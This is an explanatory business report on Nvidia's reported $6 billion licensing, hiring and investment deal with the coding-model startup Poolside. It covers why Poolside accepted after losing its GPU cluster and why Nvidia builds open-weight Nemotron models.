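# Nvidia's $6 billion deal with Poolside to build a rival to Chinese AI models

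## What Nvidia and Poolside agreed

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that developers use to build and run most large AI models. Poolside is a startup that makes AI models for writing software. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion for a licence to its model-building software, to offer jobs to 109 of its employees, and to invest a further $1 billion in Poolside. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia wanted to build a downloadable model that could compete with the best Chinese ones. Nvidia did not take over Poolside, although some coverage suggests it did. Most of the known terms come from a letter Poolside sent to its investors.

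Nvidia's chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). They were first used for video games, and they suit AI because both require enormous numbers of simple calculations that a chip can do at the same time. Selling them has made the company very large. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026, $89.0 billion of it from data centres.

Developers need GPUs both to train a model and to run it. In training, the developer feeds the model large amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces, until its output improves. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and sellers of AI services usually charge by the token. Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, relays a figure of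 45 billion tokens a day for the American telecoms group AT&T.

The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with their leading models, which customers can reach only through the developer's service or a partner's. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters (also called weights), and other people can download them, run the model on their own machines and modify it, subject to the developer's licence. 권 (2026), in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수*, a Korean news report on the deal, gives lower running costs and easier customisation as the usual reasons for choosing an open-weight model. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K3 are open-weight, as is Laguna, Poolside's family of coding models.

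Journalists often call such models "open-source", which is a little loose because a developer can publish a model's weights but withhold the data and software that produced them. Poolside published Laguna's weights, and Nvidia agreed to pay for the software behind Laguna.

### The terms

That software is the Model Factory, Poolside's in-house system for preparing data and for training and testing models. TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* gives the fullest public account of the terms and quotes the investor letter at length. The licence costs $6 billion and is non-exclusive. Nvidia can use the software, but Poolside still owns it and can license it to anyone else, including Nvidia's competitors. TNW does not report how long the licence lasts or whether it covers later versions of the software. Nvidia had not explained the price, and TNW cites Amir Efrati of The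 Information, a technology news site, who wrote that it was not clear why Nvidia was paying such a large fee.

The job offers go to 109 people who worked on Laguna, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*. In July, Poolside's chief executive, Eiso Kant, told Latent Space that fewer than 70 people built the company's model and that Poolside had fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, including himself. Latent Space concluded that the offers covered the overwhelming majority of Poolside's technical staff, unless the company had changed drastically since then. The August reports do not say how many people accepted.

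Separately from the licence fee, Nvidia is investing $1 billion in Poolside shares at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money goes in. If the full amount buys newly issued shares and nobody else invests alongside, Poolside will be valued at $13 billion afterwards and Nvidia's purchase will give it just under 8% of the company. Its total holding may be larger, because Nvidia was already an investor and had committed up to $1 billion to Poolside in October 2025, according to TNW. It is unclear from the reports how much of that earlier commitment Nvidia had paid in.

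Poolside's three founders, Kant, Jason Warner and Margarida Garcia, are staying and will keep the company. Warner was previously chief technology officer of the code-hosting company GitHub, and Garcia has run operations. Poolside dates from 2023 and, as 권 notes, attracted attention for automating coding for governments and the military. The founders have not disclosed their plans for the company and, according to the letter, are "not ready to share the updated vision".

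Poolside intends to distribute the $6 billion licence fee, by far the largest sum in the transaction, to its investors by the end of 2027 rather than use it to fund future work. According to the letter, the founders agreed to the deal because they had failed to raise $2 billion in time to pay for a cluster of 40,000 GPUs.

### Who reported what

Newcomer, a newsletter about startups and venture capital, first reported the deal on Thursday 20 August 2026, based on the investor letter. The Information reported it the same day. (PYMNTS dates that report to "Thursday (Aug. 21)", but the 21st was a Friday.) Bloomberg then reported it, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter.

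The Wall Street Journal reported the deal's purpose next, on 22 August according to 권. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026) summarises the Journal as reporting that Nvidia aims to build one of the world's most capable open-weight models. It would rival DeepSeek and Kimi K3 and be a cheaper, more adaptable alternative to the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Poolside engineers who accept are to work on Nemotron, Nvidia's existing family of open-weight models.

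These reports are less independent than they look. The Information was citing Newcomer, as PYMNTS makes clear, so its report adds little corroboration, although Forkast, a news site, describes both it and Bloomberg as having confirmed Newcomer's story. Bloomberg had its own sources and the Journal's reporters read the letter themselves, so their reports do add some corroboration.

The table shows where each term comes from. A dash means that none of the accounts named here attributes the term to that kind of source.

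| Term | Poolside's letter to investors | Other reporting, largely from unnamed people |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion licence | Yes: non-exclusive, for the Model Factory | Yes (Bloomberg) |
| Job offers | 109 people | More than 100 people (Bloomberg) |
| $1 billion investment | Yes, at $12 billion pre-money | Yes (Bloomberg), with the licence fee left out of the valuation |
| Founders stay | Yes, all three | — |
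| Payout to investors | $6 billion by the end of 2027 | A payout, with no amount or date (Bloomberg) |
| Engineers join Nemotron | — | Yes (the Journal) |
| Aim of rivalling DeepSeek and Kimi K3 | — | Yes (the Journal) |

The Bloomberg entries are based on 杨's *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*, a summary for Chinese readers. It describes the $6 billion as a fee for Poolside's models, but according to the letter, the fee is for the software that makes them. The letter is the better source on this point, and it is also hard to see why Nvidia would pay $6 billion for models whose weights it could already download.

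As of August, neither Nvidia nor Poolside had publicly confirmed any part of the deal. Neither company immediately responded to PYMNTS's request for comment, and TNW reported on 21 August that Nvidia had still not commented publicly and Poolside had not published the letter. Gear Live calls the plan for a leading open-weight model Nvidia's "stated goal" but gives no statement by a named person, and 권 describes the Journal's report as relying on sources. Nvidia's public statements were more general. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said in July that American leadership in AI would depend on how widely an open ecosystem spread. His remark is consistent with the reported aim but does not confirm anything about Poolside.

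Nvidia filed its quarterly report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 August, six days after Newcomer's story, and does not mention Poolside in the financial statements, the notes to them or management's discussion of the results. This omission is weak evidence about the deal, because the accounts stop at 26 July, before the deal became public. Nvidia did use the filing to disclose other business from August, such as its guarantees of up to $105 billion on data-centre leases for OpenAI, but that sum is more than seventeen times the Poolside fee. The $6 billion fee is less than six days' revenue for Nvidia, though it is large relative to the $7.1 billion the company spent on research and development in the whole quarter. Nvidia may have thought the deal too small to single out, or it may not yet have completed the paperwork.

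The August evidence shows that Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion, but doesn't show that it has done so. Gear Live writes that Nvidia "paid" the money. TNW's "has agreed to pay" and PYMNTS's "will pay" are safer wordings.

The letter's figures can largely be trusted, because Poolside was telling its own shareholders how much money they would get and when, and a company that misstates such things can expect lawsuits. Its description of the deal deserves more caution, because Poolside had an obvious interest in presenting itself to investors as a going concern.

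### Two errors in the coverage

Poolside keeps its founders, shareholders and software under the deal, and on the reported figures Nvidia's new investment buys a small minority stake. 권's headline calls this a roundabout acquisition, and looser accounts drop the "roundabout", but Nvidia did not buy Poolside. In an acquisition, the buyer takes ownership of the company, including its assets and debts. Nvidia did announce an acquisition two weeks later, on 3 September, when it said it would buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, for $12.9 billion (S&P Global, 2026).

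Poolside goes further in its letter, saying that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". An acquihire is the purchase of a company mainly to obtain its staff. The denial is technically correct because Nvidia is not buying the company, but Nvidia has made offers to almost the entire technical team, which is what a buyer in an acquihire wants. Latent Space points out that the arrangement is unusual. In earlier similar deals, the executives usually left for the larger company and most of the employees stayed, whereas Poolside's founders are staying and its engineers have the offers.

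Nvidia is paying $7 billion in total, the figure Forkast uses, made up of $6 billion for the licence and $1 billion for new shares. The other error is to say the deal was worth $12 billion, a figure that appears even in the web address of Latent Space's article. That is the pre-money valuation, the price the two sides put on all of Poolside's existing shares, most of which Nvidia is not buying. Bloomberg's sources said the valuation excludes the licence fee, which makes sense if the $6 billion is going to pass through Poolside to its investors. Adding the two together to get $18 billion would also be wrong, because the fee is a payment and the valuation is a price for the company's existing shares.

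### What people disagree about

People mostly agree on the terms of the deal but disagree about what they amount to. Some critics think Nvidia is paying to create demand for its own chips by giving money to companies that then spend it on GPUs. Others object to the form of the deal because it lets Nvidia obtain a rival's technology and staff without the merger review that a purchase can bring. The US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) had already written to Huang in March that Nvidia's similar $20 billion arrangement with the chip startup Groq "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". People also disagree about whether the Model Factory and 109 engineers can be worth $6 billion, and whether any American company can now catch the Chinese open-weight models, with or without them. Another question is who ends up with the $7 billion, since the charge about chip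 demand partly depends on the answer.

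## Why Poolside took the deal

Poolside's founders told their investors in a letter that they had judged the technology correctly but could not raise money as fast as the cost of competing rose. They wanted to build frontier models, those at or near the best available at the time, and each generation needs a bigger cluster of GPUs than the last. They called this "a race where capital requirements went vertical". At the end of 2025 they had six weeks to find $2 billion for 40,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's latest chips, and they failed. They believe they could still have built one very good model, but not its successor.

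Most of this matches other reporting. The main gap is that potential investors had doubts about both Poolside and the cost, but the founders don't mention the doubts about Poolside in the parts of their letter that journalists have quoted.

### The bet on code

Warner, Kant and Garcia founded Poolside in early 2023 to build artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They planned to get there through programming. *Compute, power, intelligence*, an Air Street Press article from one of Poolside's investors, explains that they chose this route because they thought writing software takes reasoning, planning and an understanding of the world, which human thought also depends on.

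Their method was reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task, a computer runs the code to test it, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Code suits this method because a computer can check the results, so the model can practise on a vast number of tasks without human graders. By October 2025 Poolside had turned a million real codebases into practice material and had trained on roughly 10,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, according to TBPN Digest's *Poolside's Eiso Kant on securing 40,000 GB300s from CoreWeave* (2025), a summary of an interview. The digest also calls this the largest such training environment in the world. That description presumably came from Kant, and it is hard for an outsider to check.

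Poolside sold an assistant that writes and edits code and answers developers' questions. Its selling point was privacy. Contrary Research notes that no code or data leaves the customer's security boundaries. According to Sacra, Poolside installed its models on customers' own servers or in their private clouds, and sent research engineers to work with customers' teams until the system was running. This appealed to defence and government buyers, some of whom keep their computers cut off from the internet. Customers could also use the models through Amazon's Bedrock service, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says Poolside was using Amazon's Trainium chips to run them cheaply.

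In October 2024, Poolside raised $500 million from investors including Nvidia, at a valuation of about $3 billion. That was a lot for a company less than two years old, but a year later Poolside would need four times as much for a single cluster.

The founders claim they were right about the technology. They point out in the letter that AI companies now earn their model revenue from coding and will soon earn it from the rest of office work. That is good evidence that they chose the right market early, but weaker evidence for Poolside's own methods, because its competitors earn most of that revenue. When the Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through* appeared in April 2026, the company was three years old and had not yet released a model to the general public. Distill Intelligence's *Poolside announces deployment on Dell AI Factory with NVIDIA*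 lists Laguna XS.2, which came out later, as the company's first open-weight model.

### How Poolside lost the cluster

On 15 October 2025 Warner and Kant announced two arrangements with CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. CoreWeave would supply Poolside with more than 40,000 GB300s for research and training, starting in December. Poolside would develop a data-centre campus in West Texas called Project Horizon, with CoreWeave as its first major tenant. The American Public Power Association, quoting the founders' post, gives the lease as 15 years on the first 250 megawatts. CoreWeave also had an option on another 500 megawatts. The whole campus was to reach 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

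Poolside was going to be both CoreWeave's customer and its landlord, an odd ambition for a company with about a hundred engineers. But Kant argued in CoreWeave's announcement that a company competing at the frontier had to be "vertically integrated from dirt to intelligence". Developers were waiting 18 to 24 months for data-centre space with power, according to TBPN Digest, and a company that owned its site would not have to wait behind richer ones.

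Some accounts merge the two arrangements. TBPN Digest describes the 40,000 chips as arriving through the Texas site, with 250 megawatts running by December 2025. That is almost certainly wrong, because satellite images from March 2026 show contractors still levelling the ground, according to Hoodline's *Remote West Texas AI Fortress Swears It Won’t Drain Fort Stockton Dry* (2026). The first cluster must have been meant for a building elsewhere.

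Poolside still had to pay for it. Later in October, Bloomberg reported that the company was raising $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, four times its 2024 valuation. According to Dataconomy's account of the report, Nvidia planned to invest $500 million, rising to $1 billion if Poolside filled the rest of the round. Investors had already committed more than $1 billion, about $700 million of it from existing shareholders. If those numbers are right, new investors had committed only about $300 million, or somewhat more. Nvidia's condition also made the round fragile, because if another investor held back, Poolside could lose part of Nvidia's money too.

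The founders describe what followed in two sentences. They had six weeks, didn't close the round in time and lost the cluster, which was due online in January. (The October announcement had said December, so either the date slipped or CoreWeave was going to deliver in stages.)

Five people familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times a slightly different account. They said Poolside could not bring the first cluster online by CoreWeave's deadline, and the two companies then ended their contract. Both accounts probably describe the same failure, since Poolside could hardly have brought the chips online without paying for them. The sources may also have been referring to delays in Texas. CoreWeave said only that the companies had chosen different paths "for their own strategic and timing reasons".

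Poolside lost both its chips and its tenant in the break. By April the fundraising talks had stalled too. Four people told the Financial Times this was because Poolside had struggled to persuade investors that it could train models as sophisticated as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The founders blame how fast costs rose, which would have hurt any startup, whereas these investors were unsure about Poolside in particular. The two problems made each other worse. Poolside needed a large cluster to show that it could build a frontier model, but investors wouldn't pay for the cluster until they believed it could. The founders can reasonably call this unfair, but the investors' caution is easy to understand, because they were being asked to accept a fourfold rise in the valuation of a company that had no public model for them to test.

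### The October round did not close

There is strong evidence that Poolside never completed the 2025 round. The founders say they missed the deadline, and the Financial Times wrote four months later that the round had collapsed. "In time" could mean that some of the money arrived later, but none of the reports on the August deal mentions it.

TNW's statement that Nvidia "committed" up to $1 billion in October 2025 is too strong, because Dataconomy describes a plan, half of it conditional on other investors, and the Financial Times refers to "discussions". Nvidia's stake from before August most likely dates from the 2024 round, so its total holding is probably not much larger than the new investment suggests.

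Under the August terms, Nvidia is investing $1 billion and Poolside is valued at $12 billion, the same figures as in the failed round. In October, though, Poolside still had its engineers and a large cluster on the way. It has since lost the cluster and agreed to let Nvidia recruit the engineers.

### The alternatives

In the public passages of the letter, the founders discuss only one alternative at length, continuing with a smaller cluster. They write that 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s would have been enough for "a great model that could rival the current frontier", but that the frontier would have moved by the following year, when a competitive model would need "far more than an order of magnitude larger cluster".

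Their own figures give a rough idea of the cost. Two billion dollars for 40,000 chips is $50,000 a chip. A cluster more than ten times the size of the one they describe would have well over 100,000 chips, or well over 200,000 at the top of their range. At that price, it would cost at least $5 billion to $10 billion, far more than Poolside had just tried and failed to raise. The cost could be higher still, because it isn't clear whether the $2 billion would have bought the chips outright or only paid for the first part of a rental.

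More money alone would not have solved the problem. The founders say data-centre space and contracted computing power are now scarce too. TBPN Digest puts the wait for a cluster at 18 to 24 months, so one ordered in January 2026 might not have been running until between mid-2027 and the start of 2028. The founders also expect the gap to widen as AI systems do more of the work of developing their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

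This is the strongest part of the founders' case. If they are right about the next generation, accepting a smaller cluster would have meant spending perhaps a billion dollars on a model that was out of date within a year or so, then facing the same fundraising problem with less money. The weak point is their estimate of the jump, "far more than an order of magnitude" in a single year, for which they give no source in the quoted passages.

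They could also have given up on the frontier and sold cheaper models that were good enough for most work. In April they seemed to favour this. The Financial Times reported that Warner and Kant were betting the market was big enough for second-tier models to be profitable, and that Poolside saw an opening with the government and defence contractors after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its AI. By August the founders had turned against the idea, at least in what they told investors. They now expect open models to make human-level capability a cheap commodity, with software and accounting among the first work affected. That would leave a small developer of coding models with thin margins.

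The founders' general belief that intelligence is a commodity is older than the deal. TBPN Digest reports that Kant already treated it as one in October 2025, when Poolside was still trying to buy its cluster. At that time he hoped Poolside could make money despite this, by profiting from applications built on top of the models. The founders seem to have lost that confidence since.

Poolside also looked for a new partner for the data centre. It talked to Google and other cloud companies, and hoped Google would back 400 megawatts at Project Horizon. A person familiar with Google's position told the Financial Times in April that the talks were no longer active. Someone close to Poolside was still confident that Google or another "stronger and better partner" would help it buy chips.

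Poolside also tried to make itself easier to invest in. It had hired Phil Drury, a veteran Citigroup banker, to help raise funds, and in January 2026 it split the data-centre business from the model business so that each could look for its own kind of investor. It planned to give developers access to a model by the end of April, hoping that good results would persuade Nvidia and the venture capital firms to resume talks. Nvidia did return, but it wanted the software and the engineers as well as shares.

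Nobody has reported whether the founders looked for a buyer for the whole company, or offered the Model Factory to anyone other than Nvidia, so it's hard to say whether this was the best deal they could get or the only one. The letter explains why Poolside left the race better than it explains why the founders chose to leave this way, though the size of the payment to shareholders must have made the deal easier to accept.

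The deal appeals to Poolside's engineers because they had a method for building models but not enough chips to use it, and Nvidia makes those chips.

### Project Horizon without CoreWeave

The Texas project has survived in a smaller form under a separate company, Poolside Infrastructure Company. Data Center Frontier's *How CoreWeave and Poolside Are Teaming Up in West Texas* describes a 2-gigawatt campus. In a press release dated 17 August, three days before news of the Nvidia deal, Poolside Infrastructure Company (2026) calls it a 400-megawatt data centre, a fifth of the original size. TNW gives 1.2 gigawatts, but the developer's own figure is the better guide to what it is building now. Poolside had also discussed 400 megawatts of capacity with Google, which may be a coincidence.

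The campus covers about 559 acres beside a ranch owned by the Mitchell family, who made their money in gas drilling. The Financial Times puts the site at half a million acres, which is presumably the size of the ranch. The developer plans to generate its own electricity on site with gas turbines. Its chief executive, Robert Bonar, told Forbes that the campus would use more water for toilets than for cooling the computers. Many people in rural Texas distrust such promises, and Hoodline reports that campaigners and some county officials remain sceptical.

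Work has continued since the deal. The press release announced a new finance chief, Justin Lagasse, who came from the energy company Avangrid. In October the local groundwater authority approved two permits to drill wells for the project, according to the Fort Stockton Pioneer's *Data center water demands take center stage at MPGCD meeting* (2026). The permits suggest that the developer does not expect to abandon the site. The project still seems to lack a tenant, since no company has publicly taken CoreWeave's place. Lenders usually want a long lease in place before they finance a data centre on this scale.

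This is weak evidence about the future of Poolside the model developer, because the infrastructure business has been a separate company since January. It is unclear from the reports on the deal whether Poolside kept a share of that business. If it did, some of the $12 billion valuation may be for land and power in Texas.

### What is left of Poolside

In the letter, the founders present Poolside as changing direction and carrying on. That is legally correct, and the company will have up to $1 billion from Nvidia to spend.

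The staff numbers suggest something closer to a fresh start. If all 109 people with offers are among the fewer than 115 engineers and researchers Kant counted, and all of them accept, Poolside keeps at most five of its technical staff, including Kant. The number could be higher, because some of the 109 may not be engineers or researchers, some may turn Nvidia down, and Poolside was recruiting over the summer. "We are hiring on every possible role in applied research and engineering," Kant said on a Latent Space podcast released less than a month before the deal became public. Either the negotiations moved quickly after he said this, or he was recruiting for a team he already thought he might lose.

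Latent Space contrasts this deal with earlier ones, including Google's with the startups Character.AI and Windsurf, and Meta's with Scale AI. Those companies lost their leaders but kept people who knew the product and could go on supporting it. Poolside still has founders who can raise money and choose a new direction, but it may have almost nobody left to maintain what it has already sold.

A bank or defence ministry that runs a Poolside model on its own servers can keep running it, since nothing in the deal removes the software. But it will eventually need updates and security fixes, and perhaps help from the research engineers Poolside used to send. Nvidia has made offers to the sort of people who do this work, and neither company has said publicly who will do it now. Poolside's partners face the same uncertainty. TechMarketView, a British research firm, has asked what will happen to Poolside's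 partnership with Atos, a French IT services group. If Atos is counting on new or improved models from Poolside, it needs to know who will build them.

The founders' plans are vague. In the letter, they divide valuable problems into those that more intelligence can solve, such as writing software or proving a theorem, and those that also need experiments in the physical world, such as curing cancer. They expect profits from the first kind to shrink as open models improve. They write that AI "will become the world's most valuable scientific discovery engine," and they think the lasting value will come from discovery because a company that runs its own experiments will own data that nobody else has.

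This hints at a company that does science with AI, but the founders don't say which science, or whether Poolside would run laboratories itself. Latent Space admits to being confused and describes them as "pivoting the company extremely hard to SOMETHING". The founders also say that superintelligence, unlike human-level ability, will probably not become a commodity, and that future profits will go to companies that get beyond the human level. But by their own account, they can't afford the clusters needed to build such models. They would presumably have to rent the best models from somebody else and rely on their experimental data to set them apart.

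At $50,000 a chip, Nvidia's $1 billion would buy 20,000 GB300s, the top of the range the founders considered enough for a great model. The founders now have the money for the smaller cluster, but most of the people who would have used it may be at Nvidia. Poolside does not appear to have announced any new product or direction between August and early December 2026.

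## Why Nvidia wants an open model of its own

Nvidia has not publicly explained the Poolside deal, but its executives had spent months before it explaining why the company builds AI models and gives them away. Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice presidents who lead Nvidia's Nemotron project, gave the fullest account in a January 2026 interview with Interconnects, *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. He said the project was "actually a business decision", not charity. Nvidia earns its money from chips and the systems around them, so it can afford to give a model away if the model helps to sell or design them.

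Nvidia and its executives give four reasons. Open models bring in new chip buyers, developers keep using Nvidia's chips when models are tuned to them, Nvidia learns what its next systems need by building models, and the United States needs open models that other countries will adopt.

Nvidia also had this goal before the deal. On 11 August, nine days before Newcomer's story, The Information reported that Nvidia wanted its next family of models to challenge the world's best open models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). Any Poolside engineers who accept will be joining a project already under way.

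### More buyers for the chips

Nvidia told shareholders in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that it had sped up its releases of open models "in support of market development". A company that can't afford to train a model from scratch can take an open one, train it further on its own data and build it into its products. The company then needs computing power both for the further training and every time a customer uses the product.

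Nvidia has reason to want many small buyers because several of its largest users are designing their own chips. Amazon runs Anthropic's models on its Trainium chips, and Google has a chip called Ironwood. In *英伟达开源战略升级*, an analysis for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 argues that a giant company with steady, predictable work can design a chip to fit it, whereas thousands of smaller companies running different models will still need general-purpose ones. 鲍 also notes that three direct customers provided 54% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 26 April 2026. Some of them may be server makers or distributors that sell to many others, so the figure probably overstates how concentrated Nvidia's end users are.

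鲍 describes Nemotron 4 as a free model that generates demand for paid computing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026), written for investors, similarly calls a free Nvidia chemistry dataset a loss leader for the company's hardware. Both are about Nemotron rather than Poolside, but the same reasoning applies easily to the deal, which would then be a bet that a better free model will sell more GPUs.

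Nvidia could earn back the $6 billion licence fee with a relatively small increase in sales. In the quarter to October 2025, it kept about 63 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit. At that margin, it would need about $9.5 billion of extra sales to cover the fee, roughly a tenth of what it now sells in a quarter. But nobody, including Nvidia, could easily tell which sales Nemotron had caused.

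Cheap models could also reduce demand for GPUs. Nvidia says Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027, will generate tokens five times faster. If each GPU produces five times as many tokens, customers will need more GPUs only if they want more than five times as many tokens. Similar fears shook the stock market in January 2025, when DeepSeek released an efficient open model, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. Nvidia's revenue rose from $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024 to $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, so those fears have been wrong so far. But this only weakly supports Nvidia's argument, because much of the growth came from developers of closed models and the cloud companies that serve them.

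### Competing with OpenAI and Anthropic

A good free model might hurt those same developers. Keegan, writing for the financial site Sherwood News, warned that large models of its own could put Nvidia "head-to-head against some of its biggest AI customers". Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published that July, recommends keeping frontier models for truly hard problems and running cheaper, specialised models everywhere else. A customer that takes this advice pays OpenAI or Anthropic less, leaving them less to spend on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could also lose as an investor, since it has made plans to put money into both companies.

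Nvidia usually says that open and closed models will both grow. Its *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* argues that businesses will combine several open and closed models, each suited to a different job. This is plausible, but it doesn't address the case where an open model takes work from a closed one.

OpenAI and Anthropic buy Nvidia's chips because they need them. Holding Nemotron back would gain Nvidia little loyalty, because its large customers are already looking for alternatives to its hardware. It also wouldn't protect those customers' prices, because Chinese developers will keep releasing free models whatever Nvidia does. 박 (2026) writes in *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발*, a Korean account of The Information's report, that Nvidia is reportedly not trying to beat the best closed models. If that is right, OpenAI and Anthropic can still charge for having better models.

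This reply holds as long as closed models stay clearly better. It gets weaker if Nvidia narrows the gap, which is presumably the goal of its hiring.

Smaller developers may have more to fear. In ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI*, Catanzaro said Nvidia wants to support the companies building on its models rather than compete with them. That is reassuring for a company that makes medical software, but less so for one like Mistral, which develops its own open models and now has to compete with a free one from a far richer company. Poolside was in the same position, and its founders chose to license their tools to Nvidia.

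### Keeping developers on Nvidia hardware

Nvidia gains from any open model that people run on its GPUs, including Kimi K3. Wanting more GPU buyers therefore explains why Nvidia likes open models, but not why it needs its own.

One reason for Nvidia to build its own model is that it can fit the model to its chips. It trained its larger Nemotron models mostly with numbers stored in four bits, a coarse format that saves memory and electricity. Most developers train at higher precision and shrink the model afterwards, which makes it somewhat less accurate. According to ByteByteGo, Nvidia took the risk of training in four bits because it knew that Blackwell, its next generation of chips, would be especially fast at four-bit arithmetic. Anyone who downloads such a model therefore has a reason to run it on Blackwell.

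Nvidia has done something similar before with CUDA, the software for programming its GPUs. Catanzaro first used CUDA in 2006 as a graduate student at Berkeley, after Nvidia's chief scientist visited and suggested he try it. He rewrote part of a machine-learning program in about fifteen minutes, and it ran about 200 times faster than his code for an ordinary processor. He later joined Nvidia. Researchers who learned CUDA wrote their programs for Nvidia's chips, and later researchers built on those programs. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Catanzaro for Interconnects, suggested that open models could help Nvidia in the same way against competitors such as AMD. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia was not trying to prevent competition, but that it was "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community".

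Nvidia was franker at its March 2026 conference, where a company document quoted the consultancy Bain as saying that "open ecosystems drive hardware adoption" and that these ecosystems now include models.

Chinese developers could use the same method against Nvidia. If the best free model ran best on chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, developers would have a reason to buy them. The Decoder relays a report that DeepSeek had trained a new model entirely on Huawei chips, but it also cites other reports that DeepSeek was still training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips after an earlier attempt to use Huawei's had failed. Nvidia has already lost much of its business in China. According to its quarterly report, customers with headquarters there provided 5% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2025, down from 23% a year earlier. It could lose more if companies elsewhere start buying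 Chinese chips to run Chinese models.

This danger is easy to exaggerate, because a model's weights are only numbers, and engineers can convert a model from one company's chips to another's with some work and some loss of speed. A model trained on Huawei chips can run on Nvidia's, and Nemotron can run on AMD's. Tuning a model to a chip makes that chip the convenient choice, which matters across millions of users, but any of them can still switch to another chip.

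### Learning what to build next

Catanzaro says Nemotron's main purpose is to help Nvidia design its chips, with increasing demand for them second. Nvidia has to decide what its chips will be good at years before it sells them, and the right choice depends on how developers will be building models by then. He says Nvidia can't simply ask them. Developers spend large sums finding out which model designs work, so they keep the results secret, even from Nvidia.

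Catanzaro thinks, for example, that developers still don't make enough use of sparsity. Since the Ampere generation of 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have been able to speed up sparse networks, in which many of the numbers are zero, by skipping the zeros. Nvidia now wants to work out for itself how to use this feature. A model's design also affects how fast the connections between chips need to be. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many parts, and those parts often sit on different chips.

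Kari Briski, Nvidia's vice president for generative AI software, told Wired that the company builds models to "stretch our systems", including storage and networking. She made a similar point to Big Technology, which dates Nvidia's work on language models to 2021.

That date makes this the most credible of Nvidia's reasons, because it shows the company was building models before ChatGPT existed and well before anyone worried about Kimi. But Nvidia could learn most of this from a model it kept to itself. According to ByteByteGo, Catanzaro answers that developers easily fool themselves about a private model, while outside users quickly find the faults in a published one. This is a fair argument for publishing models, though not necessarily for publishing the best one in the world.

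### Models for other countries

Many governments want AI that they can run and adapt themselves, often called sovereign AI. A ministry that relies on a closed American model could lose access if the developer or the US government cut it off, but it could keep using an open model whose weights it had downloaded. The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* quotes a speaker at Nvidia's March conference saying Nemotron would let the company "help every country build their sovereign AI".

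Huang and other supporters of open models connect this with American influence. They argue that if the best free models are Chinese, foreign companies and governments will build on those, and the tools and habits that develop around them will be Chinese too. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that leading Japanese companies and research institutions were building specialised models with its Nemotron models, and 24/7 Wall St. lists Germany's Jülich research centre and Japan's RIKEN among the laboratories using Nemotron. Most of this evidence of foreign interest comes from Nvidia's own announcements, and none of it shows how often these users chose Nemotron over a Chinese model.

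Nvidia also has partners in the Nemotron Coalition, which it launched on 16 March 2026 with eight members (Nvidia, 2026). Five of them develop models (Mistral AI, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Sarvam and Black Forest Labs), Cursor and LangChain make tools for programmers, and Perplexity runs an AI search service. Mistral and Nvidia were to develop the first model on Nvidia's DGX Cloud service, and the other members would contribute data, tests and specialist knowledge. That model was to be the foundation of Nemotron 4, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models*. Briski told SiliconANGLE (2026) that most organisations could not afford to build a frontier model alone. By December the coalition had added cybersecurity companies.

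The membership fits the sovereignty argument better than the patriotic one. The project meant to produce America's answer to Kimi began with Mistral, a French company, as co-developer, and its members also include Black Forest Labs, which is German, and Sarvam, which is Indian. Nvidia changes its emphasis to suit the audience. In March, Catanzaro told Wired that Nvidia was an American company that worked with companies across the world. In Washington in December, Nvidia presented its new models as a way "to advance U.S. technology leadership". The two claims are compatible, since a model that is open to everyone can still keep its users on American chips.

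### The July letter

The US government could have disrupted these plans. On 20 July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Four days later Nvidia and its co-signatories published their letter. Huang promoted it in his first post on X, writing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty," as Fortune (2026) reports.

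The signatories ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing, to pay for shared training data and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, but accept that governments should act against unlawful copying of closed models. They don't mention China or any Chinese company.

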